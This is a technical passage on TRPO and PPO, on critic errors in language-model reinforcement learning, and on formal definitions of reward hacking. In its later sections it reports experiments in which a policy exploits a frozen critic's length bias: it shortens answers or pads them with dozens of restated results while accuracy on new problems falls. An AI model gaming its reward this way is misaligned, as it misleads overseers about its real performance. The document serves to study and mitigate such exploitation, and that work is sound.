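At the old policy, $L$ and $J$ have the same value and the same gradient. Differentiating the exact formula for $J$ gives two terms, one for the change in how often the policy visits each state and one for the change in the action probabilities. The first term multiplies the change in visits by $\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)A^{\text{old}}(s,a)$, which is zero in every state at the old policy because a policy's advantages over itself average to zero. The remaining term is the gradient of $L$.

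Farther from the old policy, the surrogate can stop tracking the true return. In an invented driving task, a car reaches a bend only if it accelerates at a junction, and otherwise the episode ends with a reward of 0. At the bend, braking earns 1 and accelerating earns −1. The policy has one parameter, the probability $x$ of accelerating, which is the same at the junction and the bend. Without discounting, the true return is $x(1-x)-x^2=x-2x^2$. For an old policy with $x=0.1$, the surrogate with exact advantages is $0.02+0.6x$.

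| Probability of accelerating | Surrogate | True return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (old policy) | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.12 | 0.092 | 0.091 |
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.125 |
| 0.50 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 0.62 | −1 |

The surrogate keeps the car's probability of reaching the bend at 10%, so accelerating there seems to reduce the return only slightly. The gap between the two columns is exactly $2(x-0.1)^2$, so doubling the change in the policy quadruples the error.

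### How large a step the TRPO bound allows

TRPO measures the change in the policy by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In a given state it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_a\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\,\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}$$

The KL divergence between two policies is zero if they are identical and grows as they differ more. Changing the probabilities of two actions from 50:50 to 57:43 gives a KL divergence of about 0.01.

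Schulman and colleagues prove that

$$J(\pi)\ge L(\pi)-C\,\max_s D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi),\qquad C=\frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $A_{\max}$ is the largest absolute advantage. Their argument imagines running both policies side by side. The surrogate correctly counts the effect of the first action on which they disagree, and goes wrong only after a second disagreement, which is rare if the policies are similar. At the old policy the right-hand side equals $J(\pi_{\text{old}})$, so a learner that maximises it exactly can never lower the true return.

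With $\gamma=0.99$ and $A_{\max}=1$, the coefficient is $3.96/0.0001=39{,}600$, so a KL divergence of 0.01 carries a penalty of 396. The surrogate would have to rise by more than that to guarantee an improvement, but so small a policy change can raise it by at most about 14. Pinsker's inequality, as *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) states it, limits the total shift in action probabilities in any state to $\sqrt{0.01/2}$, or about 7 percentage points. With advantages of at most 1, the expected advantage in a state is then at most 0.14, which over 100 discounted visits adds up to about 14. The same reasoning, applied to the lemma, shows that the true return cannot fall by more than about 14 either, so the bound is not useful at this step size.

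The original paper's proof uses a looser inequality than Pinsker's. Using Pinsker's would halve the penalty to 198, but the bound could still guarantee an improvement only for shifts below about half a percentage point, such as from 50% to 50.5%.

Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical penalty coefficient leads to "prohibitively small steps". TRPO therefore drops the penalty and maximises the surrogate subject to a limit $\delta$ on the KL divergence. They set $\delta$ to 0.01. TRPO also limits the average divergence over states instead of the maximum. The proof assumes exact advantages, which no critic provides. Later use moved further from the theory. When Ilyas and colleagues tuned TRPO for three simulated robots, the best limits were between 0.04 and 0.13.

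*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) repaired part of the argument with bounds for the average divergence. These limit how far one update can lower the return but don't guarantee that it will rise. The evidence that TRPO's larger steps work is experimental. In the original tests, averaged over five runs, TRPO learned to swim, hop and walk, whereas a similar method with a fixed penalty didn't learn to hop or walk. Limiting the maximum divergence instead of the average was practical only on cart-pole, where it made learning somewhat slower. The bound is still the usual starting point for new variants, including those for language models such as *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026).

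### What PPO's clipping does

TRPO's constraint needs fairly complicated optimisation. PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaces it with a change to the objective that works with ordinary gradient ascent:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(r\hat A,\;\text{clip}(r,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\big)\Big]$$

For each recorded action, the calculation runs as follows, with the common setting $\epsilon=0.2$:

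1. Divide the action's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one. This ratio $r$ starts at 1.
2. Multiply the ratio by the estimated advantage $\hat A$. This is the action's ordinary contribution to the surrogate.
3. Replace any ratio above 1.2 by 1.2 and any ratio below 0.8 by 0.8, and multiply by the advantage again.
4. Keep the smaller of the two products, and average over the batch.

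The table shows what happens to ratios outside the range.

| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped product | Clipped product | Smaller one | Gradient from this action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Raises the ratio |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | Lowers the ratio |

In the first row, the policy has already made a good action 50% more likely. The objective is 1.2 whether the ratio is 1.3, 1.5 or 4, so its gradient is zero and the action's ratio is pushed neither up nor back down. The same is true in the third row, where a bad action has become less likely. In the other two rows the policy has moved the wrong way, and taking the minimum preserves the gradient that corrects it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this asymmetry as the reason the objective is a cautious version of the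 surrogate. However, the objective is a lower bound on the unclipped surrogate, not on the true return.

Clipping solves the problem in the driving task. Once $x$ passes 0.12, accelerating at the junction no longer raises the clipped surrogate, while accelerating at the bend still lowers it. The surrogate therefore peaks at $x = 0.12$, where the true return has risen from 0.08 to 0.091. The learner then collects new data.

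Clipping is much less reliable when states share many parameters. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) proved in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* that the gradients of other actions can push a clipped ratio farther out if they point in the same direction. Optimisers with momentum can do the same, since they continue in the direction of earlier steps. Over a million samples from benchmark tasks, the gradient condition held in 25% to 45% of cases, depending on the task. The largest ratios exceeded 4 on almost all tasks, although the nominal limit was 1.2.

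Clipping also does not limit the KL divergence. Suppose a policy chooses among three equally likely actions and the batch contains only the first. An update could leave that action's probability unchanged and move nearly all of the second action's probability to the third. Every probability ratio in the batch would be 1, yet the divergence could be arbitrarily large.

Clipping also doesn't limit the size of a single update, because every ratio starts at 1 and clipping acts only after the ratio has moved. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2020) constructs a task with one continuous action, where rewards are high around −0.9 and pure noise outside the range from −1 to −0.8. PPO found the peak and narrowed its policy around it, but after about ten rounds it drifted away and the reward dropped. When a normal distribution is narrow, a single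 action sampled from its tails can cause a large jump in the policy. The next batch then contains only noisy rewards, and the policy is too narrow to find the peak again. PPO did better on this task with a KL penalty.

Clipping can still help despite such failures. The original PPO experiments compared versions of the surrogate on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs each. Scores were scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result on each task gets 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, the best KL penalty averaged 0.74, and the surrogate with neither averaged −0.39, because it ended up far worse than a random policy on HalfCheetah. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) notes that the clipped objective defines no formal trust region (a set of policies near the old one that an update may not leave), although a separate theory gives it improvement guarantees.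 That theory covers an idealised algorithm, whereas a real run takes many noisy steps on estimated advantages.

One remedy is to give the objective a slope that pulls clipped ratios back. Wang, He and colleagues did this and used the KL divergence to decide when to clip, which improved returns and learning speed on their benchmarks.

### A policy that moved too far, or a bad critic

The surrogate that a learner actually maximises, $\hat L$, contains estimated advantages. Writing $\Delta$ for a change from the old policy, its error splits into two parts:

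$$\Delta\hat L-\Delta J=\underbrace{(\Delta\hat L-\Delta L)}_{\text{wrong advantages}}+\underbrace{(\Delta L-\Delta J)}_{\text{changed state visits}}$$

The second part of the error shrinks with the square of the step, as in the driving task. If the true gradient isn't zero, a small enough step makes this part negligible compared with the gain. The first part shrinks only in proportion to the step, as the gain does, so smaller steps don't reduce it relative to the gain.

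In the same driving task, an old policy at $x=0.3$ is past the peak. The bend is now worth 0.4 and the true slope is −0.2, so the policy should accelerate less. If the critic estimates the bend's value at 0.9, the surrogate's slope becomes +0.3. Moving to $x=0.31$ then raises the surrogate by 0.003 but lowers the true return by 0.002. A tighter trust region would reduce the loss per round, but the losses would add up to the same damage over more rounds unless the critic improved. Conversely, perfect advantage estimates would not have prevented the collapse in the first table.

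Sampling noise from finite batches adds a further error to the first part, even if the critic is good.

Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021), in *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients*, separated the effects of advantages and ratios on outliers in the gradient. At the first update on a batch, all ratios are exactly 1, so they can't cause outliers. Across eight simulated control tasks, the outliers at this update came from the advantage estimates, mainly large negative ones, and became more extreme as training went on. For actions with negative advantages, the critic's values tended to be too high. During later updates on the same batch, extreme ratios also contributed to the outliers, most strongly early in training. These measurements don't show how often the surrogate rose while the true return fell, but they do suggest that clipping helps partly by limiting the influence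 of a few extreme samples. A version of PPO that replaced clipping with a robust method of averaging gradients performed nearly as well as the standard one.

### Surrogate and return in the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues

In the best-known direct test, from 2018, Ilyas and colleagues ran TRPO and PPO on three simulated robots (Humanoid, Walker2d and Hopper), collecting 2,048 steps per round. They examined the gradient, the critic and the surrogate in turn.

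The gradient estimates agreed poorly with the ten-million-pair reference, and ten estimates from the same policy agreed poorly with one another. Agreement was worse on Humanoid than on the easier robots and declined as training progressed. Reliable estimates would have needed several times more data. The reference uses the same kind of estimated advantages, so despite its size it keeps any bias from the critic.

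To test how much the critic's large value errors mattered, they estimated gradients with the agent's own critic as the baseline, with a much better critic fitted to five million state-action pairs from the current policy, and with no baseline. The better critic clearly reduced the variance, and the agent's own critic reduced it much less. When the gradient was estimated from 2,000 pairs, the agent's critic looked only slightly better than no baseline. Yet agents trained without a baseline did far worse, so a modest improvement in each gradient can apparently add up over a training run.

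One experiment moved the policy's parameters along the direction of an actual update and along a random direction, and at each point compared the surrogate with an estimate of the true reward from a million state-action pairs. Early in training, the two surfaces roughly agreed. Later, moving in the direction that increased the surrogate often lowered the true reward, which is over-optimisation within a single update.

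With several orders of magnitude more data per batch, TRPO's surrogate matched the true reward much more closely, so sampling noise had caused much of its mismatch. PPO's update direction still consistently led to lower reward, even with the larger batches. Critic bias or PPO's tendency to move outside its clipping range could explain this, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between them because it didn't vary the critic's accuracy or the step size separately. The plots also cover only selected rounds, so they don't show how often updates fail. The agents did improve over training as a whole.

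Schneider, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, repeated some of these measurements with PPO on other control tasks. They evaluated the return and the PPO loss on a 31 by 31 grid of policies around a trained one, with 200,000 samples per policy, and the two surfaces again looked very different. Some difference is expected, because the grid follows random directions and a clipped objective is designed to stop tracking the return far from the old policy. More surprisingly, on a reaching task, the versions that learned better had less accurate gradient estimates. The true gradient is small near an optimum, so small errors can change the estimate's direction, and good performance may partly explain the poor accuracy.

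### Does a better critic matter more than a trust region?

Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025) argue in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* that PPO outperforms plain policy gradient mainly because it trains its critic more. Their plain method uses a critic to estimate advantages, as A2C does, but has no probability ratios or clipping. Its standard version updates the policy and the critic once per batch. TRPO also updates the policy once per batch, but its implementations in common software libraries train the critic for 5 to 80 steps.

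They kept the single policy update and increased the number of critic updates from 1 to as many as 100. The tests covered five tasks from the Gymnasium collection (Hopper, Walker, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid), with five runs each. Returns rose with the number of critic updates and levelled off at about 50. At that point plain policy gradient roughly matched PPO on the first three tasks and beat it on Ant and Humanoid. The final returns on three tasks, after 5 million steps (10 million for HalfCheetah), also show the effect of $\lambda$ in the advantage estimator:

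| Task | Plain, $\lambda=0.95$ | PPO, $\lambda=0.95$ | Plain, $\lambda=1$ | PPO, $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,602 | 1,965 | 2,323 | 1,611 |
| Walker | 3,458 | 2,528 | 3,124 | 1,431 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,929 | 4,489 | 4,381 | 2,604 |

On HalfCheetah at $\lambda=0.95$, the difference is small compared with PPO's standard deviation of about 2,700.

They measured value error as the discounted return from a starting state minus the critic's value for that state. With more critic updates, this error shrank and then fluctuated around zero. They attribute this to the true return often growing faster than the critic can follow, which would make the critic's estimates too low, the opposite of the overestimation in DDPG.

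The comparison between different numbers of critic updates is the strongest part of the study because nothing else changed, and it is good evidence that an undertrained critic had held plain policy gradient back on these tasks. It is less clear why more critic updates helped. The error measure covers only starting states and the overall level of the values, whereas the gradient depends on differences between actions. It also compares the critic with a policy that always takes its average action, although the critic learned from a policy that explores. The benefit may come mostly from less noise. Setting $\lambda=1$ reduces the bias that a critic adds to the advantages, but it lowered returns for both methods.

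The evidence against trust regions is weaker. On Hopper, standard PPO consistently exceeded its ratio limit, yet it outperformed plain policy gradient and a version of PPO with one pass over each batch, which both stayed within it. Staying within the limit is therefore not enough for good performance, and exceeding it need not be disastrous. But the single pass also cut critic updates from 320 to 32, so the test changed two things at once.

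The improved plain method still makes only one policy update per batch, so its results don't show what happens when a policy moves far on old data. Extra critic updates can't explain its wins over PPO, since PPO made 320 per batch and the plain method made at most 100. The two methods also differed in minibatch size and, on every task except Hopper, in learning rate (0.0007 for the plain method and 0.0003 for PPO).

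On Ant and Humanoid, PPO improved considerably when Wang, Zhang and Gao used larger minibatches and two passes instead of ten, which reduced the updates to both networks from 320 to 8 per batch. If the number of critic updates had been the main limit there, PPO should have got worse. They conclude that the default settings changed the policy too aggressively on these two tasks, which is the problem a trust region is meant to prevent.

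## What goes wrong with critics in language-model training?

When PPO trains a language model, each token (a word or part of a word) is one action, and the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. On mathematics problems, the reward usually comes only at the end, when a program checks the final answer and gives 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Without discounting, the value of a partial answer is then the probability that the current policy will finish it correctly.

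### What a token-level critic does

The critic is typically a second copy of the language model with a new output layer that produces one number per token. Suppose $\lambda=1$ and the critic estimates the chance of success as 0.3 at the prompt and 0.9 after the model finds the key step. If the final answer is correct, the tokens up to the key step get an advantage of 0.7 and the later ones get 0.1. If the model makes an error after the key step and answers wrongly, the early tokens get −0.3 and the later ones get −0.9, so the larger penalty goes to the part that contains the error.

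*Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) recounts that accurate critics for language models proved difficult and expensive to train, and that many developers switched to methods without a critic. The best known is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. If correct answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, and two of eight are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. GRPO subtracts the average from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation, so every token of a correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and every token of a wrong answer gets −0.58.

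GRPO computes advantages without a learned critic, so there is no critic error to bias the gradient. However, it gives every step in an answer the same credit, so nine sound steps followed by a mistake are penalised as much as the mistake. *S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that GRPO also needs several answers per prompt, and that each group has to wait for its slowest answer.

### Why PPO collapsed on long answers

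Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, trained the open language model Qwen2.5 32B on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition. They used the common settings of $\lambda=0.95$ and a critic initialised from a reward model. Accuracy fell as soon as training began, and the answers became much shorter. The answer checker ignores length, so the shortening must have come from the advantages.

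Yuan and colleagues trace part of the problem to initialising the critic from a reward model. A reward model learns to score finished answers, and it tends to score an unfinished answer lower the less complete it is. When it is used as a critic, its value estimates therefore rise as the answer grows, even if the reasoning makes no progress. Each rise counts as a positive TD error, and these errors add up in the advantages, which were most inflated for the earliest tokens. Yuan and colleagues argue that this drove the policy towards short answers.

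The other part is that, with $\lambda=0.95$, the critic's training targets for early tokens consist almost entirely of its own predictions. The final reward has a weight of only about 0.006 in the target for a token 100 steps earlier, and practically none for a token 1,000 steps earlier. Information about the outcome can still travel back through those predictions, but only by about 20 tokens per round of fitting. Crossing an 8,000-token answer would take roughly 400 rounds, and the policy changes in the meantime.

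Yuan and colleagues propose a remedy for each problem. In value pretraining, the policy stays fixed while it generates answers, and the critic learns to predict their final rewards before ordinary training starts. Decoupled advantage estimation then uses $\lambda=1$ for the critic's targets and a lower value, such as 0.95, for the actor's advantages. They call PPO with both changes VC-PPO. With a context of 8,000 tokens, the results were:

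| Method | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6% |
| VC-PPO without decoupling | 29.4% |
| GRPO | 35.8% |
| VC-PPO | 41.9% |

With a context of 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO reached 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GRPO was slightly ahead.

The version without decoupling is less informative about signal decay than it seems. It has the same AIME and GPQA scores as a run with $\lambda=1$ for both actor and critic, so it may well be the same run. If so, the drop from 41.9% to 29.4% shows that the actor does worse with noisier advantages, not that a decaying signal harms the critic.

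Critic errors at later states bias the policy gradient when the actor's $\lambda$ is below 1, as it was in the best runs of Yuan and colleagues (0.95 and 0.99). They claim that training the critic with a different $\lambda$ adds no bias, but their derivation shows this only for the value subtracted at the current state.

Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, kept both remedies and added five more changes. One sets the actor's $\lambda$ according to the length of the answer, at 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. On AIME 2024, plain PPO scored 5% and VAPO 60%. Removing one change at a time showed which ones mattered most:

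| Version | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full VAPO | 60% |
| Without length-dependent $\lambda$ | 45% |
| Without decoupled estimation | 33% |
| Without value pretraining | 11% |

A critic warm-up of only 50 steps made most of the difference, which is strong evidence that the critic's starting point caused the collapse. VAPO's lead over DAPO, a critic-free method that scored 50%, is harder to attribute. For example, VAPO also imitates its own correct answers, and it scored 54% without this step.

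### Predictions that stay flat within an answer

A critic can start well and still miss changes in the chance of success partway through an answer. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) took 64 answers from a PPO run with Qwen3-4B-Base. They stopped each answer at 19 points and had the policy finish it 128 to 256 times from each point. The share of correct completions often jumped or dropped sharply from one point to the next, but the critic's predictions barely moved, and sometimes moved the wrong way. The researchers call this value flattening.

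Their explanation starts from the critic's loss. With a single reward $R$ at the end and $\lambda=1$, all $T$ tokens of an answer have the same target. If $v_t$ is the prediction at token $t$ and $\bar v$ the average prediction, the loss splits into

$$\frac1T\sum_t(v_t-R)^2=(\bar v-R)^2+\frac1T\sum_t(v_t-\bar v)^2$$

The last term penalises any variation within the answer. Neighbouring states also share almost all of their text, so their gradients are similar and push their predictions closer together.

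The formula doesn't make a flat critic optimal. If half the completions from a state succeed, the target there is 1 for those completions and 0 for the others, and predicting 0.5 minimises the average squared error. With enough data, the critic would learn the jumps despite the penalty. But a long partial answer hardly ever occurs twice in training, so the critic is trained on one outcome for each and has to generalise from similar text.

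The proposed remedy, SP³O, trains the critic at only three points, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through the answer, plus one near the end of long answers. The critic's error fell by 36%, 11% and 21% at the three points, and the policy improved too. Averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks, accuracy was:

| Model | PPO | GRPO | SP³O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 37.6% | 39.3% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.5% | 47.9% | 50.5% |

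The explanation does not fit one result well. When Li, Yan and colleagues placed the three points at random, accuracy was 36.6%, slightly below ordinary PPO, even though random points restrict the variance penalty just as much and are rarely neighbours in an answer of thousands of tokens. Covering the later part of the answer may matter more, since 18% of outputs were repetitive without the extra point near the end, compared with 1% with it.

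A flattened critic is inaccurate rather than exploited. These runs used $\lambda=1$, so the critic's errors cancel in the expected gradient, but they don't cancel exactly in a finite batch, which makes the updates noisier. A critic that gives the whole answer one value also offers little more than GRPO's group average.

### Attempts to restore the critic

Shan and colleagues suspect that the usual critic cannot compute the values it is supposed to predict, because it has to produce each one in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. Complexity theory suggests that some value functions need more sequential steps than such a network can perform, however wide it is. This is a worst-case argument, so they tested it by training critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the values of one fixed policy, with ten random seeds per size. The larger critics were hardly more accurate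 than the small ones, and results varied a lot between seeds.

An alternative is a generative critic, which writes an assessment of the partial answer and then scores it from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the policy's recent success rate, because a stronger model is more likely to complete the same half-finished proof. Without training, even GPT-5 predicted the values poorly, apparently because it lacked information about the policy's ability. Larger trained generative critics were more accurate. When picking the best of eight possible continuations, one chose correctly 33% of the time, compared with 20% for the usual kind of critic and 12.5% for guessing.

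The gain for the policy was much smaller. The policy trained with the generative critic averaged 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.4% for VC-PPO and 50.2% for GRPO. Each training iteration used about 2.1 times the resources of a standard PPO iteration, but Shan and colleagues argue that faster learning per step makes up for this.

S3AC keeps the ordinary critic and changes how it is trained. Shen and colleagues found that the starting policy produces few long, correct answers, so a critic pretrained on its output learns little about them. They therefore pretrain the critic on answers pooled from policies of different strengths. They also found that the critic's new output layer produces much larger gradients than the rest of the network. Standard gradient clipping scales all the gradients down together, so the other layers hardly update. S3AC starts the output layer with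 small weights and raises the clipping threshold from 1 to 10.

With several answers per prompt, S3AC beat a modern version of GRPO on all four models tested. The average rose from 85.1 to 87.3 on the 397-billion-parameter model and from 76.4 to 80.5 on the 35-billion-parameter one. The comparison is cleaner on the larger model, because on the other three S3AC also used the critic to choose training problems of medium difficulty.

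The critic was most useful when the 35-billion-parameter model wrote only one answer per prompt, which leaves no group to average over. S3AC's best checkpoint averaged 80.9, while two methods without a critic peaked at 70.4 and 67.4 and then declined. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, though, one of those two methods scored slightly higher than S3AC (30.4 against 29.8).

### A frozen critic as the only reward

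In all of these systems, the reward still comes from checking the answer. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) removed this check and trained a policy using only the critic's scores as the reward. This directly rewards the policy for finding answers that the critic scores too highly.

They first trained Qwen3-4B-Base with ordinary PPO for 800 steps on 563,200 checked answers to mathematics problems. They then froze the critic from step 800 and continued training the policy from step 700. The frozen critic supplied both the baseline and the reward, which was now based on the critic's value at the last token of each answer. Every ten steps they measured true accuracy on AIME 2026 and another competition, with eight answers per problem.

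The critic seemed accurate enough to use, but its scores were biased against longer answers. Given a correct and an incorrect answer from the trained policy, it scored the correct one higher 96% of the time, or about 84% of the time when both answers were to the same problem. Among answers to the same problem with the same outcome, the correlation between length and score was −0.43.

In an early run, the policy over-optimised the critic's raw score and stopped reasoning. Its answers shrank by 73% within 100 steps. The critic's average score went from 0.19 to 0.70 above the share of correct answers, while accuracy on the test problems fell by 17 percentage points by step 100 and by 32 by step 230.

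Li, Li and colleagues then corrected the score for length. They sorted answers into length groups, measured how the score changed with length among correct and among incorrect answers separately, and subtracted the average trend. Four runs applied different amounts of this correction. Strength here means the correction's spread relative to the score difference between correct and incorrect answers:

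| Strength of correction | Steps | Peak AIME accuracy | Final AIME accuracy | Change in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87 | 23.8% | 17.1% | −35% |
| 16% | 141 | 24.2% | 22.1% | −4% |
| 34% | 220 | 25.4% | 19.6% | +13% |
| 56% | 257 | 29.2% | 16.2% | +34% |

The starting policy scored 21.2%. PPO with checked answers peaked at 25.0% and ended at 21.7%. The run with the strongest correction rose well above supervised training, then fell below its starting point. The runs stopped at different times, so the accuracies in the final column are not a fair comparison.

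The measured peak is inflated because it is the highest of many noisy measurements on AIME 2026, which has only 30 problems. Correcting for this gives a peak of 25.7%. A second run, which used GRPO-style advantages instead of the usual ones, also peaked at 28.3% and fell to 15.8%, so the rise and fall is unlikely to be an accident of one run.

The policy exploited length in both directions, writing shorter answers without a correction and longer ones with the strongest correction. The correction adds about 0.24 more to the longest tenth of answers than to the shortest tenth, whether or not they are right. For answers from the starting policy, this offsets the critic's bias against length, but the new policy apparently found long answers that the critic penalised less.

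Three snapshots of the strongest run show what the extra length consisted of:

| | Step 1 | Step 110 | Step 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 3,812 | 4,556 | 5,107 |
| Times an answer states its result | 1.8 | 4.1 | 67.9 |
| Answers that never finish reasoning | 25% | 36% | 91% |
| Accuracy on training problems | 43% | 53% | 50% |
| Critic's average score minus share correct | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.05 |

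By the end of training, the policy was stating its result dozens of times and reaching the 5,120-token limit. It rarely repeated itself word for word, and it was not exploiting errors in the answer checker. The return gap stayed within 0.075 throughout and accuracy on the training problems held up, so neither measure revealed the damage. It was visible in the tests on new problems and in the count of restated results.

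### Turning the score into a verdict

The remedy is to give a reward of 1 if the length-corrected score exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Li, Li and colleagues set the threshold so that, among 512 checked answers, the number that passed equalled the number that were correct. This reward agreed with the checker on 93.4% of them. Padding an answer that is already above the threshold no longer increases its reward.

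Three runs with this reward lasted 310 to 378 steps without the late collapse, and answer length stayed within 13% of its starting value. The threshold and the length correction were both necessary. With the threshold alone, answers still became 20% shorter in 100 steps and accuracy fell by 4 points, presumably because shortening an answer can raise a borderline score above the threshold.

At step 300, one of these runs averaged 41.1% on four benchmarks, and PPO with checked answers averaged 41.8%. Li, Li and colleagues conclude that the two methods match. But the starting policy already scored 40.0%, so PPO with checked answers had gained only 1.8 points, and a test with so little room for improvement can't separate the methods well.

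The threshold slows exploitation but does not end it. At first, the share of answers that passed was up to 1 percentage point above the share that were correct. By step 300, the gap had grown to about 5 points. When a random half of the answers were checked, the gap grew to only 1.3 points.

The critic also fails on text unlike its training data. When answers were limited to 1,024 tokens, under 1% were finished. In a run with that limit, accuracy on the training problems rose from 5.5% to 19.3%, but accuracy on the test problems, measured with the full token budget, fell from 49.1% to 39.1%. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, half the answers were unfinished but still resembled the critic's training data, and training worked about as well as with checked answers.

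All these runs made only one policy update per batch. In the group's earlier experiments, 23 of 29 runs with more updates per batch became unstable, compared with 8 of 45 runs with one. The group concludes that the update procedure causes the instability blamed on critics. But the runs also differed in rewards, batch sizes and starting policies, so the comparison is suggestive at best. The conclusion also doesn't explain why value pretraining alone made such a difference in VAPO. All the evidence comes from one small model on mathematics tasks.

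### Comparison with the curves of 2022

The rise and fall resembles what Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured in 2022 with learned reward models. They described the true score as a function of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. For reinforcement learning the curve was

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

and for picking the best of $n$ sampled answers it was $d(\alpha-\beta d)$. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy model. The first curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and the second at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$. Larger proxy models gave higher peaks.

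The 2022 experiments had to use a larger reward model as the ground truth. In the 2026 experiments a program checked the answers, so the decline cannot come from a flaw in a second learned judge. They also show which error the policy exploited, which cannot be read from a smooth curve, and that limiting the reward for that error prevented most of the damage. However, Li, Li and colleagues did not report accuracy against KL divergence, so it is unclear whether their curves follow the 2022 formula.

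### When an exact value is the wrong reward

A critic can also be the wrong reward even when its values are exact. Suppose a developer rewards the policy after every step with $Q^\mu(s,a)$, the exact action value of some older policy $\mu$. The policy can reach an answer by a one-step route that is always correct or by a three-step route that is correct 80% of the time, whatever the policy does along the way. The older policy chooses each route half the time, so its value at the start is 0.9.

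| Route | True return | Sum of action values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | 1 | +0.1 |
| Long | 0.8 | 2.4 | −0.1 |

A policy trained on the action values takes the long route, because it is rewarded three times for the same chance of success. The advantages rank the routes correctly, because the long route loses 0.1 at the first step, when the chance of success drops from 0.9 to 0.8, and gains nothing afterwards.

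Jia, Rakhlin and Xie proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) that the advantage function of any policy $\mu$ is a sound reward for training a new policy $\pi$. By the performance difference lemma, the advantages of $\mu$, summed over each episode and averaged over episodes generated by $\pi$, equal $J(\pi)-J(\mu)$, where $J$ is the expected true return. Since $J(\mu)$ is constant, any change to $\pi$ that raises this average raises the true return by the same amount, even if $\mu$ is a poor policy.

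The frozen critic of Li, Li and colleagues avoids the problem of repeated rewards because it gives a reward only once, at the last token. An exact critic would return the checker's verdict for a finished answer and, for an unfinished one, the chance that the older policy completes it correctly.

The theorem requires exact advantages, and switching to a critic's estimated advantages would not have removed the length bias. In text generation, the current text and the chosen token determine the next state, so the critic's estimate of each advantage is its value after the token minus its value before. Summing these estimates over an answer cancels the intermediate values and leaves the final value minus the value of the prompt. The policy cannot change the prompt, but it can still steer towards final states that the critic overrates.

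## Is exploitation of an imperfect objective inevitable?

None of the remedies described so far makes an estimate perfect, so it matters whether an imperfect one can be safe to maximise. Several theorems that seem to rule this out prove only weaker claims.

### Reward functions that disagree about policies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied the case where the proxy is a reward function. They call a proxy and a true reward function hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, with

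$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')>J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi')<J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if switching from some policy $\pi$ to another policy $\pi'$ raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true value of 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because ignoring only the kitchen can create or break ties but can't reverse a ranking.

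These two reward functions are unhackable only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also choose at random, one policy could clean the attic half the time while another always cleans the kitchen. The first policy has the higher proxy return (0.5 versus 0) but the lower true return (0.5 versus 1), so the same two reward functions are now hackable.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, on any set of policies with an open subset, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. A set has an open subset if it contains some policy and every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to it.

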